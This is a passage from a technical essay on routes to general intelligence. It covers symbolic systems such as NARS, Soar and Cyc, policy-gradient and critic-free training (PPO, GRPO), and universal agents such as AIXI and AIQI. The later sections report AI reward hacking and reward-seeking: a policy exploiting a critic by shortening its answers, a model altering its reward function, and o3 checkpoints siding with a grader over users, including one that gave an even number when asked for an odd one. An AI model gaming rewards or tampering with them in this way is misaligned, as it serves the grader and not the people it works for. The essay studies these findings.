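While Hyperon combines many methods, Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is meant to do almost everything with one logic, designed for an agent that never has enough knowledge or time. Any statement about the world can be revised. Each statement has a *frequency*, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a *confidence*, which grows with the amount of evidence. In the usual version, n pieces of evidence give a confidence of n/(n + 1).

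If the robot has found the fire door open on 3 of 4 trips, the statement "the door is open" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If a second robot has found it open on 3 of 6 trips, pooling the evidence gives 6 of 10, so the frequency falls to 0.6 and the confidence rises to about 0.91. But if the second robot's record included trips from the first robot's log, pooling would count those trips twice. As SingularityNET explains, Wang's logic combines two views only when their evidence is independent, and otherwise keeps the one with higher confidence. The delivery robot could therefore revise a belief after a single trip without counting a repeated report as new evidence.

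Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, is closer to a theory of how a mind makes one decision after another. Rules that match the contents of a short-term memory propose actions, and Soar selects one. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar treats the impasse as a new problem and may look ahead to solve it. It then stores the solution as a new rule so that it doesn't have to repeat the work, which is called *chunking*. A Soar robot that had planned the route to room 12 could learn a rule for going straight to the corridor whenever it was in the post room with a parcel for room 12.

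### Lenat and Marcus on what language models lack

The best-known recent argument for explicit knowledge comes from Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues that training on text makes language models plausible but not necessarily correct. Much of what people know is too obvious to write down. For instance, hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, although everyone assumes it. People also combine facts in long chains to reach conclusions that nobody has stated before. Lenat and Marcus conclude that a trustworthy general AI needs a large store of explicit knowledge and a program that can reason over it in many steps.

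They illustrate this with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? A program can work this out from six rules of thumb:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
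6. Happy people smile.

The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It combines statements two at a time, deriving first that people love their daughters and then that this person loves this daughter. After several more steps it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. These steps are also the program's explanation of its answer.

Explicit rules can be very compact. Storing a separate fact for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as that a moose is not a mouse, would take on the order of a hundred million facts. Cyc's developers instead gave it the biological classification of species and one rule, which is to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is a subgroup of the other. That rule is about living things rather than how to act, so it bears on premise 3 of the original argument, which is that the only compact rules are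 rules for acting.

Lenat and Marcus also argue that the knowledge needs a richer language than an ordinary knowledge graph. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but logic separates them by the order of two symbols, ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"):

∃k ∀s: k is the king of s

∀s ∃m: m is the mother of s

In the first formula, all Swedes have the same king, while in the second, each Swede can have a different mother. People also nest statements inside one another, as in "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to…", and a general reasoner has to understand such statements.

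Their evidence against language models is out of date. In one example, ChatGPT said Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which, as the AGI Society notes, requires agents to infer goals and plan their actions. Language models can evidently do many-step reasoning without a hand-built store of common sense.

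The argument about trust has lasted better, because a model's written reasoning can still be an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. The simple agents that solved Erdős problems also relied on Lean, a symbolic system, to check each proof. This resembles the partnership that Lenat and Marcus recommend. In one of their examples, statistics suggested links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them spurious. Cyc then looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. Such a chain usually implied something else, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) shares the concern about language models but objects to Cyc on the practical grounds that it is proprietary and complex.

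### Where the symbols and rules come from

In the parcel example, a person chose the facts, the rule and the three actions. If the parcel were too heavy to lift, the planner could not plan to push it along the floor, because nobody had described pushing. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) describes a narrow AI as one that usually needs human reprogramming when its context or task changes a little. By this test, the planner is general across rooms and goals, but it is still narrow in the kinds of action it can use.

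Cyc's developers found rules by studying what writers leave unsaid. When a writer says that somebody led a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, readers know the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. A developer would record this, then try to generalise it, perhaps to "animals have heads", while allowing for exceptions. Developers write these rules one at a time, so the method's success depends on how many rules common sense contains and how quickly people can write them.

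Few defenders of symbols now rely on people alone to write down knowledge. Goertzel recalls that writing down all the knowledge needed for human-like thought seemed absurd to him. In Hyperon, programs would look for recurring patterns in the graph and turn them into new rules, and language models would help translate text into logic. Lenat and Marcus tried such a translation with GPT-3. The result looked right at first glance, but it contained a basic error. The original question asked whether someone had touched a blue object on a certain date, and the logical version had the date doing the touching instead of the person. They still thought such translations might be useful drafts for Cyc to correct.

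A deeper difficulty is how symbols get their meaning, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. The planner uses "room 12" only as a label. Replacing it everywhere with "blob 12" would change none of the planner's deductions, and nothing in the graph would help it recognise the room through a camera. Hyperon's designers propose that the system learn to connect symbols to what it perceives. After seeing many pictures labelled "cat", it would learn which pattern of activity in a neural network corresponds to the node for "cat".

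Under this reply, perception does need learning, and probably neural networks. But it doesn't follow that an agent must predict reward, because the network can learn from labelled pictures without receiving any reward. The objection is therefore a strong argument against writing everything by hand, but it only weakly supports either half of the claim about general intelligence.

### Keeping inference under control

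A program that derives everything it can will soon have far too many conclusions. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could give Cyc tens of billions of new conclusions, nearly all of them irrelevant to any particular question. Richer logical languages make this worse because a general method for reasoning in them has many more combinations to try.

Cyc's developers responded by separating what the system knows from how it reasons. Cyc can hold the same knowledge both in rich logic and in other forms that suit particular problems, and it has more than 1,100 specialised reasoners that use those other forms. For example, to decide whether the city of Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on. A specialised reasoner has already stored the result of every such chain and looks it up. The general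 prover was meant as a last resort, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The developers switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

Shortcuts like these show that fast inference doesn't have to depend on a learned policy, though people have to write the shortcuts. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, its developers showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. But nobody can supply such guidance by hand for every kind of task (premise 4).

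Hyperon would learn which inference steps to take. Goertzel and colleagues call this choice the biggest challenge for PLN and every other logical reasoning system. They propose to start with easy problems, find out which sequences of steps worked in which contexts, infer general principles from those patterns, and use them on slightly harder problems. The method was still a plan in 2023, and they say it needs a great deal of data and computing power.

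If the plan works, Hyperon will have something much like a learned policy. The observation is the current state of the problem, the action is the next inference step, and the system learns to choose better steps from its successes and failures. AlphaProof learns to choose proof steps in much the same way. Hyperon's facts would still be explicit, but it would learn how to use them.

### Reasoning with uncertainty

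A symbolic system can keep a rule that has exceptions, although critics often picture symbolic reasoning as too brittle for that. Nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default, and it answers questions by collecting arguments for and against. In an example with premises from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc has an argument for each language, and it chooses Basque because the rule about Vitoria is more specific.

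Long chains of default rules are still risky, as Lenat and Marcus accept. They report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were independently right 99% of the time, all hundred would be right only about 37% of the time, though the conclusion might still be true and other arguments might support it. Systems such as PLN and NARS deal with the risk by carrying a measure of uncertainty through each step, but this takes more computation and requires reasonable starting values.

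To choose an action under uncertainty, a planner also needs probabilities and a way to compare outcomes. At the junction with the fire door, the simple planner could find routes through both corridors but had no way to choose between them. Somebody could add the time each route takes and the probability that the door is open, and tell the planner to minimise the average time. It would then calculate an average of five minutes for the left corridor and four for the right, and turn right. These averages are predictions of travel time, and multiplying them by −1 would make them predictions of a simple kind of reward. But the planner calculates them from stated facts and doesn't learn them from past rewards. A defender of the original claim therefore has to explain why the *learning* is necessary, which again depends on premise 4.

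### Who supplies the goals

The parcel robot has no goal until somebody gives it one, but somebody also has to decide what a reward-learning robot is rewarded for. An explicit goal has the advantage that people can read it before the robot acts. The goal "Parcel 7, is in, room 12" also refers to the parcel itself, whereas a reward-learning robot may come to pursue a high number in its reward register.

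A general agent will also need many smaller goals that nobody has listed. Planners can derive some of these by working backwards from a larger goal. To put down a parcel in room 12, the robot must hold the parcel and be in the room, so both become subgoals. Goertzel and colleagues also allow Hyperon to form new top-level goals from new concepts and from whatever has become important in the graph. They draw on the philosopher David Weinbaum, who holds that an intelligent system organises itself, with goals appearing and dissolving along the way, and that pursuing a goal or a reward isn't what makes it intelligent.

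Weinbaum's idea fits the way people abandon some goals and find others, as Goertzel says he has done in his own life. However, engineers can test little of it, because it doesn't specify which kinds of self-organisation would lead to competent action. If Hyperon chose its own top-level goals, it would also lose some of the advantage of having goals that people had read and approved.

### Reward and program search inside symbolic systems

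Several of these systems already use methods that their supporters are sometimes thought to reject. Soar uses reinforcement learning to adjust its preferences among actions. It also, in a way, learns a policy from search, because its chunking turns the results of look-ahead search into rules that the agent can reuse without searching again. People can read these rules, whereas AlphaGo Zero stores the results of its search in a neural network's parameters.

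Hyperon's evolutionary learning is a search over programs. If those programs choose actions and are scored by the results, the search closely resembles the evolution strategies that adjust a neural network. The main difference is that it changes a program's structure as well as its numbers. Goertzel and his co-authors describe reinforcement learning as giving more attention to procedures that have led to good results and making them more likely to be chosen in similar contexts. They say Hyperon's reasoning and attention systems together would already do this implicitly. They expect standard reinforcement learning to be useful for controlling a robot's movements, but doubt that it works well when no reward has a simple connection to the agent's actions.

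Symbols and the numbers in neural networks are less distinct than they once were. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) presents a version of Lisp, the classic programming language of symbolic AI, that represents its symbols as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The two traditions therefore differ largely in how an agent stores what it has learned.

Cyc is a better test of the necessity claim than Soar or Hyperon, because people write its facts, its rules and most of its shortcuts.

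## Whether a directly learned policy avoids predicting reward

The two proposed routes to general intelligence, learned reward prediction and a policy improved by search, are separate only if an agent can improve its policy without predicting reward. REINFORCE stores only the policy's parameters, so it appears to do this, but it weights every update by the return, which is the quantity a value function predicts.

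Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that policy learning needs value. They write for researchers who model the behaviour of people and animals, some of whom doubt that brains store values and favour policy learning because it seems not to need them. Fox and Loewenstein take these doubts seriously but think that switching to policy learning does not resolve them.

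### The policy gradient theorem

Their argument starts from a theorem that Sutton and three colleagues published in 2000. Let J(θ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in situation s and following the same policy from then on. The direction in which J rises fastest is then

∇J(θ) = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

where E is the average over the situations the policy leads to and the actions it chooses there. The second factor is the parameter change that would make an action more probable, and the first is that action's value. Value therefore appears in the formula for improving a policy, whichever algorithm does the improving.

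If the delivery robot knew the correct values at the junction, it could weight its right turns by 6.6 and left turns by 6.2. REINFORCE instead weights each left turn by the return the robot actually receives, 8.1 or 4.3, which gives the same update on average. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that each return is an estimate of Q. They call this estimate a "volatile" representation of value because the agent doesn't keep it from one run to the next.

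The robot could not learn which way to turn at the junction from immediate reward alone, because that reward is 0 whichever way it turns. Immediate reward is enough only when each choice brings its reward at once and has no later consequences, as when choosing between slot machines. Expected immediate reward and value are then equal. Psychologists often use such tasks, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has encouraged the mistaken idea that policy learning uses only immediate reward.

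### From using returns to representing value

Fox and Loewenstein are right that a policy-gradient learner needs information about returns, but the further claim that it represents value is weaker. After a left turn, REINFORCE updates the policy using a return of either 8.1 or 4.3. The value of turning left is the expected return, 6.2, which never appears in any update. It affects the policy only through the combined effect of many updates.

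The sampled return also comes too late to be a prediction. The robot could use a prediction on arriving at the junction, but it can compute the return only afterwards, by adding up the rewards it has received. No learned component produces this sum, and it cannot inform the choice that led to it.

Some versions of the method never calculate a return. The agent keeps a running total, called an eligibility trace, of the parameter changes that would make its recent actions more probable. At each step it multiplies the trace by γ and adds the change for the newest action. When a reward arrives, it moves the parameters by the reward times the trace. In the corridor with three positions, a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9, the trace is 0.81g₁ + 0.9g₂ + g₃ when the reward arrives, where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the changes for the three actions. REINFORCE gives the same sum, because it multiplies each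 change by the return that followed the action.

Fox and Loewenstein mention these versions in a footnote and reply that a mathematical transformation could still read out the value. This is a weak test of whether a policy predicts reward, because a value can be recoverable without ever being computed, just as a list of past trips determines their average length even if nobody works it out.

The same standard would also blur the other half of the claim. Fox and Loewenstein point out that an agent that learns only values still has a volatile policy, which it derives from the values whenever it acts. If volatile representations count, every value learner has a policy and every policy learner has a value function, so the "or" in the claim no longer separates two kinds of agent. Fox and Loewenstein accept this result and see both methods as alternating between evaluating the current policy and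 improving it. That is a fair description of the training, but a policy can be evaluated from rewards already received, without predicting future ones.

They argue more broadly that value comes from the objective. Anyone who maximises an expected sum of discounted rewards has already introduced value, whatever method they use. They add that value in this sense exists only under certain assumptions, including exponential discounting and indifference to risk. Policy-gradient methods can still work when these assumptions fail, provided the agent can score a whole run, even if that score can't be divided into scores for single actions. For example, a robot could learn from a single score at the end of the day, the lower of its scores for speed and quietness. This is a reason to treat policy learning and value prediction as separate, since policy learning can work where there is no well-defined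 value to predict.

### Training with a critic and without one

The most widely used method with a critic is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017. For each action, PPO estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The simplest estimate is the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). PPO can also include more actual rewards before using the critic's prediction for the rest. At one extreme, it uses the whole return and subtracts V(s), so the critic is only a baseline.

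PPO then makes actions with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. To stop a few lucky runs from changing the policy too much, it limits how far each batch of experience can change a probability, often to 20% of its previous value. If an action has a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, PPO gives no further credit for raising that probability above 0.60 until the agent has collected new experience.

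For a language model, the critic is usually a second large network. According to De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Without Critics?*, PPO typically keeps four models in memory when people's preferences supply the reward: the policy, the critic, a frozen copy of the original policy, and a reward model that scores the answers.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from 2024, drops the critic. The model answers a question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage,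 so GRPO also penalises the correct steps that came before a mistake. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The average of 0.25 estimates the model's chance of answering this question correctly, so it is a kind of value. GRPO measures it only after the model has finished all eight answers, and must measure it afresh for each question. A critic can give an estimate before the model starts answering, even for questions it has never seen. GRPO therefore avoids learning to predict the return. It still relies on learned reward prediction in the wider sense if the rewards come from a reward model that has learned to predict human judgements, but not if a program checks the answers.

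Such training works well enough that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The change followed the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO.

### A possible hidden value signal

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, ask why training without a critic works so well on language models, and answer that "critic-free" does not mean "value-free". To adjust a network, training software works backwards from the outcome and calculates how sensitive it is to each of the network's internal numbers. Suppose that every step from the internal state s to the later rewards were smooth. If R is the return from that moment, then

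E[∂R/∂s] = ∂V/∂s

On average, the sensitivity of the return equals the slope of the value function. When the delivery robot is four minutes from the recipient, the value of its position is about 6.56 and falls by about 0.69 per extra minute of distance. A learner with only the slope can determine that the robot should move closer, but it can't recover the value of 6.56.

A language model's steps aren't smooth because it chooses each token from a fixed list. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that much of the signal bypasses these choices through attention, which lets the network draw on its processing of earlier tokens. They derive a limit on the error, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next token.

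One test of the idea used 20 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. The task was to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the correct one. Each checkpoint's predicted gain from GRPO was an estimate of the usable signal multiplied by an estimate of how much reward the model could still gain. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gain was about 0.60. Adding the checkpoint's starting reward to the prediction gave a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward.

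Asadulaev and colleagues describe their set-up as partly toy-like. Its reward depends directly on the probability of a single answer token, so it can't show how credit is assigned across a long chain of decisions, which they set out to explain. Even if their hypothesis is right, the signal is a gradient that exists during an update. The model doesn't learn to output it, so the agent couldn't consult it as a prediction.

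### When a critic helps

De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free methods on five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid walk. They ran each configuration ten times, with a million steps per run. PPO with its critic did much better on every task except CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

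In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running animal, no critic-free method learned when later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, but GRPO made progress with a discount factor of 0.9. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks in which a run never ends early. In the others, a run can end early in a fall or a success, so even a crude comparison can separate good runs from bad ones.

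The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of critics. GRPO is meant to compare attempts from the same starting point, but these groups mixed runs with different starting points, which may be why small groups did better than large ones. In the main comparison, PPO also used a different discount factor and updated after shorter stretches of experience.

Wei and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts the learner collects before each update, and how heavily PPO relied on its critic's predictions of later reward. The control tasks were HalfCheetah and Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a weight and balances it. For these they used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The language models solved mathematics problems or carried out long tasks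 by typing commands into a computer.

| Task | Actions per attempt | GRPO against PPO with heavy reliance on the critic | GRPO against PPO with light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | Ahead from batches of 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | Ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | Ahead from 4,096 | Behind at the largest size |
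| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | Behind at the largest size |
| Mathematics | Varies | Ahead from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Computer commands | Varies | Not tested | Level at 2,048 |

Two properties of the updates explain most of this pattern. Without a critic, updates are noisy but point in the right direction on average. A critic reduces the noise, but if its predictions are wrong, the average direction is wrong too. Larger batches shrink the noise and leave the error in direction unchanged. Wei and colleagues approximate how well an update lines up with the ideal one as

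c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c measures how well the average update lines up with the ideal (1 is perfect). Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one without has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With batches of 100, they score about 0.57 and 0.30. With batches of 10,000, they score about 0.80 and 0.95. The lines cross at a batch size of 1,500. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's measured noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts grew from 5 actions to 200, which fits its need for larger batches on longer tasks.

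On the computer tasks, PPO outscored GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two were level at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computing, 91 GPU-hours against 342. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing. However, these critics were helped by access to information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or the tests that would grade the task. The computer tasks also had only one training run per setting.

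A better critic can help further. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested ordinary critics for language models, which produce a number in a single pass. These did not become reliably more accurate as they grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. In one solution, it gave a correct opening 0.6 and lowered the score to 0.1 when the model wrongly dismissed a valid answer, whereas GRPO would have penalised the opening too.

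Shan and colleagues used each method to train an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 51.90% with the reasoning critic, 50.39% with an ordinary critic and 50.22% with GRPO. The reasoning critic's 1.7-point gain over GRPO required a lot of compute, about 2.1 times as much per iteration as standard PPO. The ordinary critic learned faster than GRPO early on, but its advantage was negligible by the end.

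### A critic in place of the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic during an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it, and then used its predictions as the only reward for further training. After 300 steps, the model averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a model that continued with real rewards.

Both models started at 40.0%, so neither method produced much improvement, and the 41.1% comes from a single run. The critic also learned from about 560,000 attempts that a program had marked right or wrong. The experiment shows that predictions learned from real reward can then replace it for a while.

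It also shows how a policy can exploit a prediction. The critic tended to give longer answers lower scores, even among equally correct answers to the same problem. When Li and colleagues used its raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. They stopped this by correcting for length and converting the score into a pass or fail.

The critic's main practical advantage was its ability to score unfinished answers. In another pair of runs, Li and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which left about half incomplete. Training with the frozen critic gave an average validation score of 47.6%, against 46.6% with real rewards, and used 264 GPU-hours instead of 327. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, hardly any answers finished, and the model's validation score fell from 49.1% to 39.1% even though its success rate in training rose.

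### Whether a critic is ever indispensable

De Oliveira and colleagues call learned critics "essential for long-horizon tasks", but their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Every method had the same million steps and little tuning, so the results show only which method learned more under those conditions. The others might still learn the tasks with more training, since more attempts can in principle compensate for noisier updates.

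Learning without a critic may take too many attempts to be practical. PPO, which uses a critic, still led in some HalfCheetah tests with 65,536 attempts per update and 5,000 updates, or more than 300 million attempts. An office robot cannot make that many deliveries, or return eight times to the same junction at the same moment, as GRPO would ideally require. A critic is therefore most useful to an agent whose experiences are long, costly and hard to repeat. Some such agents might be unable to learn in practice without a critic, but none of these experiments establishes that, and a world model might let them practise without one.

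### What the finished policy aims at

Developers usually discard the critic when training ends, so an agent trained with PPO acts on its policy alone. The policy might still predict reward internally. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) challenges the assumption that a policy trained on reward must pursue it. The argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE.

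Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has not given it a reason to press the button. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers reward to the completed task when it can have only one.

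Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Selection for reward also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training task, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This argument is weaker when doing the intended task does not always earn the most reward during training. A policy that predicts what the grader will reward then scores higher than one that only does the task, so training tends to favour it.

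In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner has since conceded that language models know about reward before this training starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a system that tampers with its reward as an end in itself, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

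A policy could also predict reward without aiming at it, for example by using an estimate of future reward only to notice that a plan is going badly. Turner's argument removes one reason to assume that the finished policy predicts reward, but does not rule it out.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. They took several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write code in different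 styles.

The copies increasingly sided with the grader as o3's reward-based training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less. In two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended far more than the early one's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. In a separate example, a late checkpoint answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after a stray note in the prompt said that a grader rewarded even ones.

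This is good evidence that a trained policy can act on predictions about reward without a separate critic when it chooses, but not that it has to. Højmark and colleagues themselves supplied the beliefs, and the early checkpoints depended on those beliefs much less.

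## What theorems about general agents require

Only a proof can establish that every general agent must have a particular component, since experiments with trained systems show at most that it helps. Some of the relevant theorems are about idealised agents that have unlimited computing power but must learn everything from experience. Others assume that an agent performs well on many goals and derive what it must contain.

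### AIXI

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it chooses. It considers every program that fits its experience so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). At step k of a life that ends at step m, it takes the action

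aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum adds up the weights of the programs q that would produce a particular future, and the bracket is the total reward in that future. Each earlier Σ averages over what AIXI might observe next, and each max picks the best action at that step.

Suppose only two programs fit the delivery robot's experience. In a 10-bit program the fire door is open on every visit, and in a 12-bit program it alternates between open and shut, starting with open. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so after one visit with the door open, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to finding it open again. The robot turns left, because at those odds turning left is worth more than turning right, as it was when the caretaker left the door open four days in five. If the door is shut, the robot drops the 10-bit program because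 it no longer fits.

AIXI therefore learns to predict reward, but through a world model, and it also uses an enormous look-ahead search. Its design does not include logic. Hutter considers the field's early focus on deduction a mistake, and regards logic as a limiting case of uncertain reasoning in which all probabilities are close to 0 or 1. He expects AIXI to learn logic if logic helps it collect reward, but says nobody has shown this.

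No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes an approximation that replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The same approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given their rules.

Whether AIXI is the best possible agent also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives that policy a score close to the maximum. Another choice gives AIXI, with its original weights, a score close to 0. AIXI is optimal by its own weights, which is a weaker result than the phrase "most intelligent agent" suggests.

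### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that does not search through its own future actions. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. For example, to evaluate a left turn, it predicts what it would probably do afterwards and how the environment would respond, and averages the resulting rewards. It then takes the action with the highest average. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, because they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

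The robot might predict that after turning left it would linger at the charging point, because it usually has. It would then assign a lower value to turning left, even if an ideal robot would go straight past. But each time the robot reaches the charging point, it compares its actions again and may find that leaving is better. Its predictions of its own behavior then improve, and so do the choices that rely on them.

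According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI if it explores enough and suitable assumptions hold. The original proof relied on assumptions that later researchers found unjustified. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid those assumptions in a proof for a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random. This version comes close to the optimum but does not quite reach it.

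### AIQI

Kim and Lee's main result concerns an agent that goes a step further and drops the model of the environment as well. Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI) predicts only its own return. They describe it as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimal behaviour in such a general class of environments. It repeats this loop:

1. For each available action, it predicts how likely each possible return over the next H steps is, given its whole history.
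2. It averages those returns to get an estimated value for the action.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.
4. It adds the action, the observation and the reward to its history.

The predictions in step 1 come from a weighted mixture of hypotheses. When the agent learns the actual return, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to that return. If two hypotheses start with equal weights and assigned the actual return probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the first now has three times the weight of the second.

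The return from an action is not available until H steps later, so AIQI can't record it beside the action immediately. It uses N predictors in rotation, each of which records a return only at every Nth step. With H = 3 and N = 4, the predictor for step 9 uses the returns from steps 1 and 5. The return from step 5 depends on the rewards at steps 5, 6 and 7, which have all arrived by step 9.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's expected return eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of the best achievable and stays there. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires the agent to act at random no more than once in a thousand steps, look 66 steps ahead, distinguish at least 1,000 levels of return and rotate through at least 104 predictors.

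The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. It also compares the agent with the best possible behavior from its present situation, so a robot that fell down the stairs while exploring would still count as optimal if it then acted as well as it could from the bottom. Even so, AIXI can't meet this standard. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof that no deterministic agent can meet it for any tolerance below a quarter. The proof doesn't apply to AIQI, because some of its actions are random.

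### The assumption behind AIQI and the guarantee it lacks

AIQI's guarantee requires a *grain of truth*, which means that the correct predictor must be among its hypotheses from the start. This is hard to satisfy because the correct hypothesis has to describe the results of AIQI's own behaviour. The return after a left turn, for example, depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its predictions. If the hypotheses consist of all computable predictors, AIQI itself is not computable, so the correct one may be missing.

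Kim and Lee avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output. The programs can query the oracle too, and it answers at random wherever a fixed answer would contradict itself. With such an oracle, the set of hypotheses can include the correct one. This is a standard solution in the field, but it takes the theorem even further from any machine someone could build.

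AIQI also lacks a guarantee that AIXI has. Suppose a robot learns from the log of an older robot that always stopped for a long charge after passing the fire door. The recorded returns for turning left are low, so AIQI predicts a low return and turns right, because it has learned the value of turning left and then behaving like the old robot. AIXI could use the same log to learn where the corridors lead and then plan a route past the charger.

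Hutter proved in 2002 that if any agent can become optimal from experience generated by another policy, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that in such cases AIQI sometimes fails to get even within a small tolerance of optimal. So a learned world model is useful here for more than speed, because it lets an agent reuse experience of behaviour that it would not repeat.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent among other learners needs to predict the future, because those learners keep changing, whereas ordinary model-free methods fit a policy to the past. Their idealised agents predict both their observations and their actions. But AIQI, though model-free, doesn't assume a fixed world, because its predictions depend on the whole history. Kim and Lee show that if several AIQI agents meet the theorem's assumptions, each eventually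 responds almost as well as possible to the others.

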